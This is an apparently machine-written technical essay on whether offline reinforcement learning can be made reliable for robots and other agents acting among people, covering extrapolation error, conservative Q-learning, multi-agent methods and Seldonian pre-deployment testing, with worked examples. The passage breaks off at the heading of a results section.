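# The reliability of offline reinforcement learning where agents and people interact in safety-critical settings

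## Learning from fixed records to act among people and other agents

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded interactions, without collecting new ones. It appeals most where trial and error could injure someone, and in many such places the agent will work next to people or machines that its designers do not control. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) give the example of a warehouse where several robots carry packages from the shelves to the loading area. The operator controls only one of them, perhaps because the others run proprietary software. Some of the others slow down to avoid crashes, while some drive fast and recklessly to meet a throughput target. The controlled robot can hurry next to a cautious robot, but hurrying next to a reckless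 one may end in a collision. Zorzi and colleagues used the warehouse only as an illustration and ran their experiments on three small games.

At each moment the robot is in a *state*, which includes its own position and load and the positions of the robots around it. It takes an *action*, such as braking or turning, and receives a *reward*, a number the designer chooses to express the robot's purpose (say, 10 for each delivered package). Since the other robots act too, what happens next depends on the *joint action*, the combination of all parties' actions at that moment. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

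A *value function* gives the return to expect from a given starting point. Most of the methods discussed here learn the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It obeys a simple recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action that the policy takes there, and E an average over possible outcomes. Training makes many small updates that bring the left side closer to the right side. The right side also contains an estimate, so the method learns each estimate partly from another.

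### Why learn from records

In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the agent acts with its latest policy, gathers experience, improves the policy and acts again. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline version as learning from a dataset that stays fixed during training. A doctor, a driver, an older controller or another source has already produced the data by following a *behaviour policy*. The *learned agent* acts in the world only after training.

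Medicine is a clear case for learning from fixed records. Levine and colleagues observe that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and that using a partly trained one is out of the question. Hospitals already hold treatment histories, however, from which a policy could learn. In the warehouse, an online learner has to crash in order to learn to avoid crashes. Training in a simulator instead is difficult because, as Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) point out in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, people have far too many biases and quirks for anyone to write them all into a simulated person.

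Imitation learning also works from records. It copies what the recorded person did, which is sound if that person did well. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards too, so it can in principle do better than its data by combining good parts of different recordings. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. In one recording, a player changes their mind and drops a plate on the counter. In another, a player sees a nearby plate and picks it up. An agent that combines the two can learn that leaving a plate next to a person gets that person to serve the soup, although nobody in the data did this on purpose.

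The ability to improve on the records also creates a problem. The agent has to take actions, or sequences of actions, that the records do not contain, and it has to estimate their results beforehand.

### Extrapolation error

When the warehouse robot reaches a crossing as another robot approaches, it can wait, creep forward or cross at full speed. In this example, each action has a true value of 1. The records contain thousands of examples of waiting and creeping, so the estimates for those two actions are about right, at 0.9 and 1.1. The records contain no full-speed crossings, but the neural network still estimates their value from the cases it treats as similar, and here that estimate is 2.5. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimate will cross at full speed.

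The estimate for full speed could be 2.5 even if full speed led to a collision and its true value were −50, because the data contain no record of full speed that would lower the estimate.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The network's estimates can be too high or too low. If it had valued full speed at −0.5, the learner would have ignored that action and lost nothing. But choosing the maximum favours estimates that are too high, and the more unrecorded actions there are, the more likely it is that one of them has the highest estimate.

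The error then spreads to earlier decisions. One step before the crossing, the robot chooses between the aisle that leads there and a detour. With a discount of 0.9 and no reward on the way, the aisle's true value is 0.9. The value update, however, uses the highest estimate at the crossing, 2.5, and so values the aisle at 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. The robot therefore chooses the aisle over a detour worth 1.5, even if the network estimates the detour perfectly, and heads for the crossing, where its estimates are worst. One step further back, the estimate is about 2.03, while the true value is 0.81.

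An online learner would cross at full speed, collect a return of about 1, and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such over-optimism can even be useful online, since it sends the agent to places where it has little data. If full speed means a collision, though, the agent has to collide before it can correct the estimate. An offline learner never collects that return during training, so its estimate stays at 2.5 until deployment, when any harm from the error falls on the people and machines nearby.

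Missing data is the most obvious cause of error in estimating an action's value, and Fujimoto and colleagues describe two more. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the records may contain too few examples of an action to show how likely each outcome is. Training also gives the most weight to what is common in the records, so the estimates can be poor for the actions that the new policy prefers.

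Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time with no safeguard against extrapolation. In one test, two agents ran DDPG on the same data for a million steps, but only one had generated the data by acting. The other did much worse in every trial. Learning from an expert's data also failed, because the learner soon began choosing actions unlike the expert's and its value estimates diverged. Levine and colleagues reproduce a similar result for another simulated robot, whose performance first rises and then falls sharply as training goes on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it.

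### Distribution shift and long tasks

Extrapolation error is part of a wider problem called *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the data and those the agent meets in deployment. *Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain the situations and joint actions that a policy would produce. According to Levine and colleagues, the shift during training concerns actions, because the value updates require estimates for actions that nobody recorded. After deployment, it also concerns states. For example, a robot that drives faster than the recorded ones reaches crossings at speeds and times for which it has no data.

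The second effect also applies to imitation. Levine and colleagues cite a result for the most favourable case, in which every recorded state comes with the correct action. If the learner errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε. If it can instead gather data under its own policy and get the correct actions for those states too, the bound grows with Hε. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 10 and 0.1. These are worst-case figures, but the gap has a general cause. One mistake can take the agent into a state unlike any in the data, where the low error rate no longer holds, and it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run.

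Errors in value estimates can also grow with the length of the task. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that when a fixed policy moves through a chain of states without randomness, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end. If those errors behave like nearly independent noise, the typical error at the start of a task with H steps is about √(H × L), where L is the average squared one-step error, which training keeps small. With one-step errors of about 0.1, the starting value is off by about 1 in a task of 100 steps and by about 2 in one of 400. If the errors are all positive, they do not cancel, and the starting value is off by about 10 in a task of 100 steps. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the values are right.

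In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data helps by giving four standard offline methods up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount, on four difficult simulated robot tasks. They also removed gaps in coverage and unfamiliar goals as far as they could. Every method still failed completely on the hardest task, which involves moving eight cubes. They attribute this to the length of the tasks, and they got much better results by shortening the chain of updates, for instance by letting each update span several recorded steps. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data.

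Each of these robots was alone in its simulator. When other agents are present, the outcome of an action also depends on what they do at the same time.

### One learned agent, or a learned team

In the warehouse, one learned agent works among *partners*, meaning any people or agents, friendly or not, that it acts alongside and does not control. Zorzi and colleagues treat this as a case of *ad hoc teamwork*, which is cooperation with unfamiliar partners without prior agreement on how to coordinate. Researchers in this area usually assume that partners mean to cooperate, which is reasonable for warehouse robots but less so for drivers in a hurry. The records contain only how partners behaved towards the old behaviour policy. Zorzi and colleagues assume *stationarity*, meaning that partners follow the same policy in deployment as in the data. They also assume that a partner's choice in a given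 state does not depend on which policy the learned agent follows.

Hong and colleagues contrast their work, where the partner is a person, with research that trains a group of agents jointly. If the warehouse operator owned every robot and trained them all from the same logs, no robot would have an unfamiliar partner, but all of them would change their behaviour at once. Four robots with five actions each have 625 joint actions in every state. The logs may contain each robot's new action hundreds of times but never all four together. The main hazard is therefore a failure of coordination, in which each robot acts sensibly given what the others used to do. When only one agent is learned, the greater hazard is a partner who responds in a way the logs do not record. A deployment can combine the two, as when a fleet with a single owner drives among pedestrians.

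### What "safety-critical" and "reliable" mean

IEEE's reference article *Safety Critical* defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure could kill or seriously injure people, significantly damage property or do major harm to the environment. For agents that move among people and other machines, the main harms are injury to people and damage to equipment.

NIST, the US standards institute, adopts an international definition of reliability in its guidance on AI risk: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. No finite set of records can establish "without failure" for a policy that has never run. Records could support a statistical claim that harm stays below a stated rate, with a stated confidence. For example, an operator might require fewer than one collision per 10,000 crossings, at a confidence level of 95 per cent. The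 confidence level, written 1 − δ, limits the risk of wrongly concluding from the records that the robot meets the required rate; here δ is 0.05. Any such claim applies only under the given conditions, because a policy that is reliable among cautious robots may not be reliable among reckless ones.

Zorzi and colleagues express this in a form that a computer can check. A *constraint function* g measures a behaviour to ensure or avoid, such as collisions. It is kept separate from the reward so that no number of quick deliveries can offset a crash. A policy P is acceptable if Pr(g(P) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, and the "best reliable policy" is the acceptable candidate with the highest return.

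Researchers disagree about how to bring a learned agent up to such a standard, although one system may well use several of their remedies:

- Keep the agent close to its data by giving low value to actions with few records behind them, a principle known as *pessimism* that conservative Q-learning puts into practice.
- Test the finished policy statistically before anyone uses it, and deploy nothing if no candidate passes, as the Seldonian algorithm of Zorzi and colleagues does.
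- Impose explicit safety limits, both in training through constraint functions and in operation through a *shield*, a component that blocks actions judged unsafe before the agent can take them.
- Let the agent learn through interaction, on the ground that old records cannot show how partners will respond to behaviour they have never met.

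## The case for keeping the agent close to its data

The records show what followed each action they contain. For any other action, the learner has only an extrapolated estimate, which may be far too high. If harm comes from actions the data do not support, a pessimistic method can prevent it by giving those actions a low value, so that the agent avoids them. The designer does not have to list every possible accident beforehand or model the agent's partners. A warehouse operator also knows roughly how often the old controller hit something. A learned agent that stays close to that controller should hit things about as often, as long as the other robots behave as before.

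### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the principle into practice by adding a penalty to ordinary value training. When the agent chooses from a list of separate actions, training minimises

α · mean[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ] + ½ · mean[ (Q(s, a_rec) − target)² ]

Both means are over the dataset, and a_rec is the action recorded in the data for state s. The last term is the ordinary training loss, with the right side of the earlier recursion for Q as its target. The logarithm term is a smooth approximation of the highest estimate in the state, so minimising it lowers the estimates for whichever actions look best. Subtracting Q(s, a_rec) raises the estimates for recorded actions. α sets the strength of the penalty, and α = 0 gives ordinary training.

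At the crossing from the previous section, the estimates were 0.9 for waiting, 1.1 for creeping forward and 2.5 for full speed. The logarithm term splits its downward push in proportion to exp Q, so these actions receive 14, 17 and 69 per cent of it. Suppose the recorded robots waited 60 per cent of the time and crept forward 40 per cent. The lift is split in those shares, so the net push is 46 percentage points up for waiting, 23 up for creeping and 69 down for full speed. The squared term soon halts the two rises, because the records include the returns from waiting and creeping. They include no returns from full speed, so its estimate keeps falling until the learner selects another action.

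Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, a policy's estimated value is at most its true value in every recorded state, with probability 1 − δ. This estimate averages over the actions the policy would take. The estimates for single actions can still be too high, because the penalty raises the values of recorded actions. More records per state allow a smaller α. The proof also assumes that every action occurs at least occasionally in each recorded state, which is untrue of full speed at the crossing. The theorem does not cover that case, where the protection comes from the way the penalty raises and lowers values, as just described.

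Kumar and colleagues also show that in the simplest setting, where a table holds all the values, the method maximises the return in the recorded data minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. Before scaling by α, the penalty in a given state is 1 if the new policy always takes an action recorded there half the time, and 99 if that action was recorded one time in a hundred. From this they derive a guarantee that the new policy's return falls short of the behaviour policy's by no more than a margin ζ, again with probability 1 − δ. The margin shrinks with more data and grows steeply with the length of the task.

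In simulation, the gains were largest when the data mixed good and bad behaviour, as real logs usually do. On a mixture of random and expert data for a hopping robot, the method scored 110.5, while the best earlier method scored 11.1. A score of about 100 matches an expert. When the data came from a single policy, the method did about as well as earlier methods or slightly better. In the two hardest mazes it scored only about 15, but every earlier method had scored zero.

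### What the records have to cover

Pessimism also reduces how much data a single agent needs. Suppose the records cover a good policy worth 10, and pessimism lowers its estimate to 9. The learner picks the policy with the highest estimate, so its choice has an estimate of at least 9. If no estimate exceeds the true value, the chosen policy is worth at least 9. This argument doesn't require records of bad policies, so a hospital need not have tried every harmful dose. It does require pessimism, because without it the policy with the highest estimate may simply be the one with the largest error.

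Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual condition that the data must contain everything the best policy does, even if rarely. Formally, for every pair of state and action, the share of time the best policy spends on that pair divided by the pair's share of the data must be finite. In games between agents with different interests, data that covers only one policy well is no longer enough.

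### Safe behaviour under wrong rewards

Li and colleagues also found that pessimism can keep an agent safe when its rewards are wrong. They trained agents to make the simulated robot hop forward, but replaced the rewards in the data with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The policies often did better than the policy that had produced the data, and they kept the robot upright for longer. Some even beat policies trained on the true rewards. The effect appeared with five offline algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, on dozens of datasets.

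The way people collect data can help a pessimistic learner avoid failure. For example, a recording of a hopping robot ends when the robot falls. The learner gives low value to anything outside the recorded data, so it favours actions that keep it within that data for a long time, and those actions keep the robot standing. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it were maximising the given reward under a constraint never to leave the recorded states and actions.

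Good performance under a wrong reward requires pessimism and data that cover the best policy. The data must also have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias, meaning that policies that stay within the data and do well on the wrong reward also do well on the true one. The agent is safe if all the recorded states are safe, because it is unlikely to leave them.

In the warehouse, whether pessimism makes the agent safer depends on how the logs were collected. If staff stopped the robots before every near-collision, the logs end before those events and pessimism steers the agent away from them. If the logs contain hundreds of fast, close passes that happened to end well, the agent treats those passes as familiar and pessimism does nothing to discourage them. Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias can conflict with the user's intention, and that even the right reward would then not produce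 the right behaviour. Broader data improve the best policy an agent can learn from correct rewards, but they can also make the agent more sensitive to incorrect ones.

Their finding also weakens the evidence from benchmarks. A method may score well because the dataset makes failure unlikely, so they recommend also training the method with wrong rewards and comparing the results.

### Joint actions and partial replacement

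Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 (10⁵) possible joint actions in every state. Even if a state occurs a thousand times, the logs can contain at most 1 per cent of its joint actions. A penalty on unrecorded joint actions would apply to nearly all of the team's options, good or bad.

Jin and Montana (2025), in *Partial Action Replacement*, address this problem by changing only some of the agents' actions at a time. To update its estimates, a learner needs a value for the next joint action, and the usual approach takes all five robots' actions from the new policies. Partial action replacement starts from the joint action in the log, replaces the actions of one or a few robots with their new policies' choices, and leaves the rest as recorded. With one replacement, the network has to extrapolate over one changed action instead of five.

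Their main algorithm, SPaCQL, takes a weighted average of the values it gets from replacing one action, two actions and so on. Ten networks estimate each value, and the more they disagree about a value, the less weight it gets. If the spread of their estimates is 0.5 for one replacement, 1 for two and 2 for three, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the average number of replaced actions is about 1.6. The algorithm also keeps a conservative penalty for each agent.

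Jin and Montana prove that the distribution shift grows in proportion to the number of agents that deviate. Say that each robot's new policy differs from its old one on 1 per cent of occasions. If the robots choose independently, the joint action differs on at most 1 per cent of occasions when one robot changes and on at most 5 per cent when five do. The number of possible joint actions never enters the calculation. Because a changed action also alters later states, the bound carries a factor for the length of the task:

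shift ≤ γ / (1 − γ) × (sum of the individual differences)

For five robots at 1 per cent each, a discount of 0.9 gives a bound of 0.45 on the shift. A discount of 0.99, common in longer tasks, gives a bound of 4.95, which is uninformative because the shift is always between 0 and 1. The theorem shows that the shift grows slowly with the number of agents, but it may still be large.

The proof requires that the agents in the data acted independently, given the state. Suppose that two robots take turns at a crossing using a radio signal missing from the logs. Half the time the first goes and the second waits, and otherwise the reverse. Changing the first robot's "wait" to "go" while keeping the second robot's recorded "go" produces a joint action that never appears in the logs and ends in a crash. Jin and Montana allow for such correlation by adding a term κ to the sum of differences. Here κ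 is 0.5, which already raises the bound to 4.5 at a discount of 0.9. The guarantee is therefore weakest for well-coordinated traffic, which a safety-minded operator would most like to learn from.

Jin and Montana tested their algorithm on simulated particle games and on a simulated running robot whose joints are controlled by several agents. It had the best average score on 10 of 16 tasks, including every dataset of random behaviour and every dataset from the early stages of training. In one game with random data it scored 94.3, against 68 for the next best method, but with expert data for the same game it scored 112.3, against 135.2 for the best method. These scores measure overall return, not how often agents collided, and Jin and Montana write that complete safety guarantees are still pending.

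Partial replacement also leaves a gap in coordination, since each agent learns its best response to recorded actions although its teammates are changing too.

### When small deviations break a team

The shift bound measures how often agents deviate, but not how much harm each deviation does. In *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) found that this harm can be large. They compared two ways of turning value estimates into a policy. The first pushes each agent towards the highest-valued action and penalises distance from the data. The second imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those that look better than average. A single agent often does better with the first method, because it can choose actions slightly outside the data. In a team, performance dropped sharply when individual agents did this, and the second method was more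 reliable.

Lee and colleagues also found that good data do not ensure stable estimates. Many multi-agent methods combine the agents' separate values into one team value. Adding them is stable but cannot represent some tasks. In a small test game, it led the agents to a safe reward of 7 when 8 was available. A neural network can represent the better option, but its estimates grew exponentially even on expert data, because it fed each agent's errors into the shared value and later updates amplified them. Lee and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the training error by the spread of the current values, which leaves the correct solution unchanged. Across 16,384 runs, how values were combined and how a policy was extracted mattered far more than the rule for learning the values.

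Lee and colleagues left out explicit value penalties, such as conservative Q-learning's, because they argue that these do not extend naturally to online learning. Their experiments support staying close to recorded actions in a team, but do not show whether lowering the value estimates of unrecorded actions is a good way to do it.

### Weighing bad outcomes

All of these methods maximise average return. Suppose a shortcut returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, while a detour always returns 6. The shortcut averages 7, so an ordinary learner takes it. A risk-aware learner might compare the average of the worst 15 per cent of outcomes, called the *conditional value at risk*. This is −10 for the shortcut and 6 for the detour, so that learner would take the detour.

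In *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues combined this risk measure with conservative Q-learning. Their networks estimate a spread of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. The conservative penalty deals with missing data, and the risk measure deals with chance in the environment. They tested the method on three simulated drones that collect readings from 15 sensors on a grid. Part of the grid is a risk region, where each step carries a 10 per cent chance of a penalty.

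| Offline method (agents trained jointly) | Average return (thousands) | Average of worst 15% (thousands) | Time steps with a drone in the risk region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without pessimism | −4.90 | −5.49 | 8.29% |
| Conservative Q-learning | −3.85 | −4.47 | 17.7% |
| Conservative, with a spread of returns | −1.40 | −2.18 | 8.56% |
| The same, maximising the worst 15% | −1.36 | −1.85 | 5.83% |

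The risk-aware version did best on all three measures, so caution did not reduce return in this test. It still entered the risk region on about one step in seventeen. Conservative Q-learning achieved a higher return than the method without pessimism but spent twice as long in the risk region. This is one small simulation, but it shows that pessimism about missing data can leave an agent more exposed to a danger that the data do contain.

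### Frozen habits

An agent that stays close to its data picks up the behaviour recorded there. The guarantee of Kumar and colleagues is relative to the behaviour policy, so it gives little assurance of safety if that policy drove fast past people. Pessimism can also steer the agent away from a safe action because that action is rare in the data. For example, logs from a smoothly running warehouse may contain no emergency stops, and a conservative learner would then give them a low value.

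Better algorithms can remove some of the excess pessimism. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, base each update on several recorded steps instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's real value. They report less over-pessimism, a guarantee that the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, and better results than single-step methods on a standard benchmark.

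A more direct reply is to let an operator decide how far the agent may depart from the recorded behaviour. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) train one policy that takes a setting λ between 0 and 1 as an extra input. At 0 the policy copies the recorded behaviour, and at 1 it tries to maximise predicted return. During training they draw λ at random, mostly near 0 or 1, and score the policy in learned models of the environment. The operator starts at 0, raises λ in small steps and lowers it again as soon as performance drops.

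Some setting of λ, which adjusts the agent's caution, matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 of 16 simulated datasets with features typical of industrial control. Performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell as λ changed, so an operator could find a good setting by adjusting it in small steps. A fixed degree of caution is riskier for the operator. Conservative Q-learning was the best earlier method on one of these datasets, but on another, with mostly poor data, it scored −292 while three other methods scored between −110 and −130.

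The procedure requires the operator to run each setting on the real system, including the first one that turns out worse. That is acceptable if the worse setting only uses more fuel. Collisions are harder to handle this way because they are serious and rare. If a new setting causes one collision per 1,000 crossings, ten times the limit in the earlier warehouse example, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the first 1,000 crossings pass without one. Swazinna and colleagues also simulated no other agents, so nobody could react to the change in λ.

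### A low value is not a safety limit

Critics can accept everything above and still deny that pessimism makes an agent safe. Conservative Q-learning gives a lower bound on expected return, but a policy with a high expected return can still cause a rare, severe accident. The bound also excludes any harm that the reward leaves out. In addition, the theorem requires an α that depends on constants an operator would not normally know. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues tuned α automatically or fixed it by hand.

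The penalty is also only relative, making unrecorded actions less attractive than recorded ones in states that the data contain. Once a partner's unexpected move has put the robot in an unfamiliar state, all of its estimates there are extrapolations, and it still takes the action with the highest estimate.

Defenders of pessimism can argue that staying near the data makes unfamiliar states rarer, and the results of Li and colleagues support this for an agent on its own. But this argument doesn't establish how rare those states are, and an operator can't determine from α or the value estimates how many collisions to expect per 10,000 crossings.

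## The case for a statistical test before deployment

Advocates of statistical testing allow any training method but require the finished policy to pass a test before deployment. The operator states a requirement, the test checks each policy against recorded data, and a policy that fails is not deployed in the warehouse. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gave this approach a general form.

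### Stating what must not happen

Designers usually discourage harm by adding a penalty for it to the reward. Thomas and colleagues object that balancing the penalty against the main goal takes expertise that a doctor or a warehouse manager may not have. Even with the right penalty, a learner with limited data can return a harmful policy by mistake. The manager can't rule out the harmful policies either, because nobody can tell from a neural network's weights whether it will make a robot hit someone.

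The manager can, however, recognise harm in a log. Under the framework of Thomas and colleagues, the user scores each recorded run, for instance −1 if it contains a collision and 0 otherwise, and chooses δ. The designer of the algorithm then has to guarantee that

Pr( g(a(D)) ≥ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the dataset, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns for that dataset, and g is the constraint function. (Thomas and colleagues use g to measure undesirable behaviour, so their inequality is reversed.) The probability is over possible datasets. If 100 warehouses each collected a log and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, on average no more than five would end up with an unacceptable policy.

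Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. A Seldonian algorithm must be able to return "no solution found", since the user may have asked for something impossible or supplied too little data. On their website, UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers explain that they require only a high probability of avoiding harm because an algorithm that had to guarantee it would never cause harm could not act at all.

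The user still has to list the harms. Thomas and colleagues write that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered.

### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the idea on type 1 diabetes. People with this condition often inject insulin before meals. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar high, which does damage over the long term. Too much makes it dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma and even death. A dose calculator can use the formula

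dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

where CF and CR are settings that differ from person to person. Take a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate and a blood sugar 50 mg/dL above the target. With CR = 10 and CF = 12.5 the dose is 10 units, and with CR = 8.5 and CF = 10 it is about 12. For the simulated patient in the main experiment, the settings behind the smaller dose were nearly ideal, while the others often led to dangerously low blood sugar.

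In the simulation, a doctor chose a range for each setting, and the patient used a different pair of values from those ranges every day. The algorithm considered 27 options for narrowing the ranges. An option passed only if the data showed, with δ = 0.05, that it would not increase low blood sugar compared with the doctor's original ranges. The algorithm returned the passing option with the highest estimated reward.

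In 200 trials, the algorithm with the test never returned a change that increased low blood sugar. It sometimes returned a new policy after one month of data and always did so after five. A comparison algorithm without the test often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised a reading below the target twice as heavily as one equally far above it. With roughly 75 days of data, the comparison algorithm was also safe in about 95 per cent of trials. The tested algorithm began to return policies frequently at about the same point, so the test caused little delay, and users did not need to know in advance that 75 days would be enough.

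Thomas and colleagues present this as a proof of principle, not for clinical use. They call the algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* because its statistical bound assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is approximately true for large samples. They had found that algorithms with strict bounds often need large amounts of data.

### No worse than the present policy

The diabetes algorithm compares each new policy with the one already in use. Researchers call the general problem *safe policy improvement*. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gives the practical reason for it: decision-makers are unlikely to switch to a learned policy that might do considerably worse than their current one. The usual requirement is

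Pr( return of new policy ≥ return of present policy − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is the loss that the operator will tolerate. The guarantee for conservative Q-learning in the previous section has this form.

Thomas and colleagues treat earlier methods of this kind as a special case of their framework, in which the only undesirable behaviour is a lower return. That definition is too narrow for a warehouse, where extra deliveries could outweigh extra collisions in the return. The diabetes algorithm instead compares policies on a separate score for harm, where higher means less harm. A candidate policy passes only if the lower bound on its score is at least as high as the upper bound on the present policy's score.

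An operator with a good safety record can use this comparison without setting an absolute limit. But if the current policy is reckless, a new policy that is no worse may still be unacceptable. Simão also shows how algorithms can find better policies with orders of magnitude fewer records by exploiting independence between variables. For example, a robot's battery level does not depend on the position of a robot at the other end of the building. The next section describes how other researchers combine policy improvement with a shield.

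### Estimating a new policy from old episodes

Zorzi and colleagues adapted the Seldonian approach to an agent that works among unfamiliar partners. Their algorithm takes these inputs:

- Recorded episodes, with everyone's actions and the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its own.
- A set of ℓ candidate policies for the learned agent.
- The number of partners, and a list of possible partner types (say, cautious and reckless) with a policy for each.
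- The reward function, and one or more constraint functions, each with its own δ.

The candidates can come from any training method, including the pessimistic ones.

The algorithm first splits the episodes into a training set and a validation set. It builds a model from the training set and reserves the validation set for the test, because using the same episodes for both could bias the estimates.

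The algorithm builds its model by counting how often each joint action led from one state to another. It then assigns each partner the type that makes that partner's recorded actions most likely. Suppose a cautious robot brakes at 90 per cent of crossings and a reckless one at 20 per cent, and a partner braked at seven of ten recorded crossings. This record is about 70 times as likely under the cautious type as under the reckless type, so the algorithm picks "cautious", even if the partner is of a third type missing from the list.

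The validation episodes show what happened under the old policy, while the operator wants to know what would happen under a new one. *Importance sampling* closes this gap by giving more weight to episodes that the new policy would produce more often. Suppose the old policy waited at 60 per cent of crossings and crept forward at 40 per cent, and a candidate would wait at 30 per cent and creep at 70 per cent. A recorded creep then gets a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and a recorded wait gets 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. For a whole episode, the algorithm multiplies the ratios of all the steps:

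w = Π P_new(aₜ | sₜ) / P_old(aₜ | sₜ)

An episode with 20 creeping crossings gets a weight of about 73,000, while one with 20 waits gets a weight of about one millionth. The weighted average is correct in expectation, but a few episodes can dominate it.

These weights depend only on the learned agent's own actions, because the partners' probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. The huge number of joint actions therefore does not inflate the weights. This assumes that partners neither change nor react to the new policy, which a later section examines.

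Zorzi and colleagues reduce the remaining noise with a *doubly robust* estimate, which uses the model's predictions and corrects them with the recorded outcomes. For each episode it is

Σ γᵗ · [ wₜ · (gₜ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)) + wₜ₋₁ · V̂(sₜ) ]

where wₜ is the weight up to step t and gₜ is the recorded constraint value. Q̂ is the model's prediction of the constraint total after an action, and V̂ is its average over the actions that the candidate would take.

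Suppose an episode has one crossing, and g is 10 for waiting and 8 for creeping. A candidate that waits 30 per cent of the time and creeps 70 per cent has a true average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. If the model correctly predicts 10 for waiting but wrongly predicts 7 for creeping, it estimates the candidate's average as 7.9. Importance sampling alone turns a recorded wait into 0.5 × 10 = 5 and a recorded creep into 1.75 × 8 = 14. The doubly robust values are 7.9 for the wait and 7.9 + 1.75 × (8 − 7) = 9.65 for the creep. If 60 per cent of the recorded actions are waits and 40 per cent are creeps, both methods average 8.6, but the doubly robust values lie much closer together, so fewer episodes are needed for a reliable average.

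The estimate is unbiased if either the behaviour policy's probabilities or the model is correct. Zorzi and colleagues rely on the probabilities, so if the algorithm infers the wrong partner type, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased.

### From an estimate to a decision

Suppose an operator has four candidates and sets δ = 0.05, with g defined so that zero is the limit of acceptable behaviour. For one candidate, the validation episodes give a mean constraint value of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is on the right side of zero, but that could be luck. Student's bound subtracts a margin for this:

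lower bound = mean − t × (standard deviation / √n)

Here n is the number of episodes, and t grows as the allowed risk shrinks. If each of the four tests had a 5 per cent risk of passing a bad policy, the total risk could reach 20 per cent. The algorithm therefore limits the risk for each candidate to δ/ℓ = 0.05/4 = 0.0125, which makes t about 2.25.

| Validation episodes | Risk allowed per candidate | Lower bound | Result |
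|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0125 | 0.004 | Pass |
| 200 | 0.0125 | −0.020 | Fail |
| 200 | 0.05 (no correction) | 0.002 | Would wrongly count as a pass |

In the formula for the margin that Zorzi and colleagues print, the square root also covers the standard deviation. The calculation here uses the standard form, which Thomas and colleagues also print.

The number of episodes needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 100 candidates instead of four, this policy would need about 760 episodes to pass instead of about 350. But the list of candidates has to be complete before the test. An operator who gets "no solution", trains new candidates and tests them on the same episodes is running more tests than the correction allows for.

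Student's bound relies on the same bell-curve assumption as the diabetes algorithm. Zorzi and colleagues also offer the empirical Bernstein bound, which holds for any sample size without that assumption but requires more data. If the values in the example span a range of 4, the same candidate needs about 2,000 episodes to pass under this bound.

It also requires estimates that are never negative, so Zorzi and colleagues add a constant to each one. Their proof that the constant is large enough assumes that no importance weight exceeds 1. This assumption fails whenever a candidate differs from the behaviour policy, because the weights average 1 and some must be larger, like the 1.75 above. A larger constant would repair the proof but loosen the bound.

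A candidate passes if its lower bound is above zero for every constraint. The algorithm then estimates the return of each candidate that passed and picks the one with the highest estimate. If none passed, it returns "no solution".

### Results in three games

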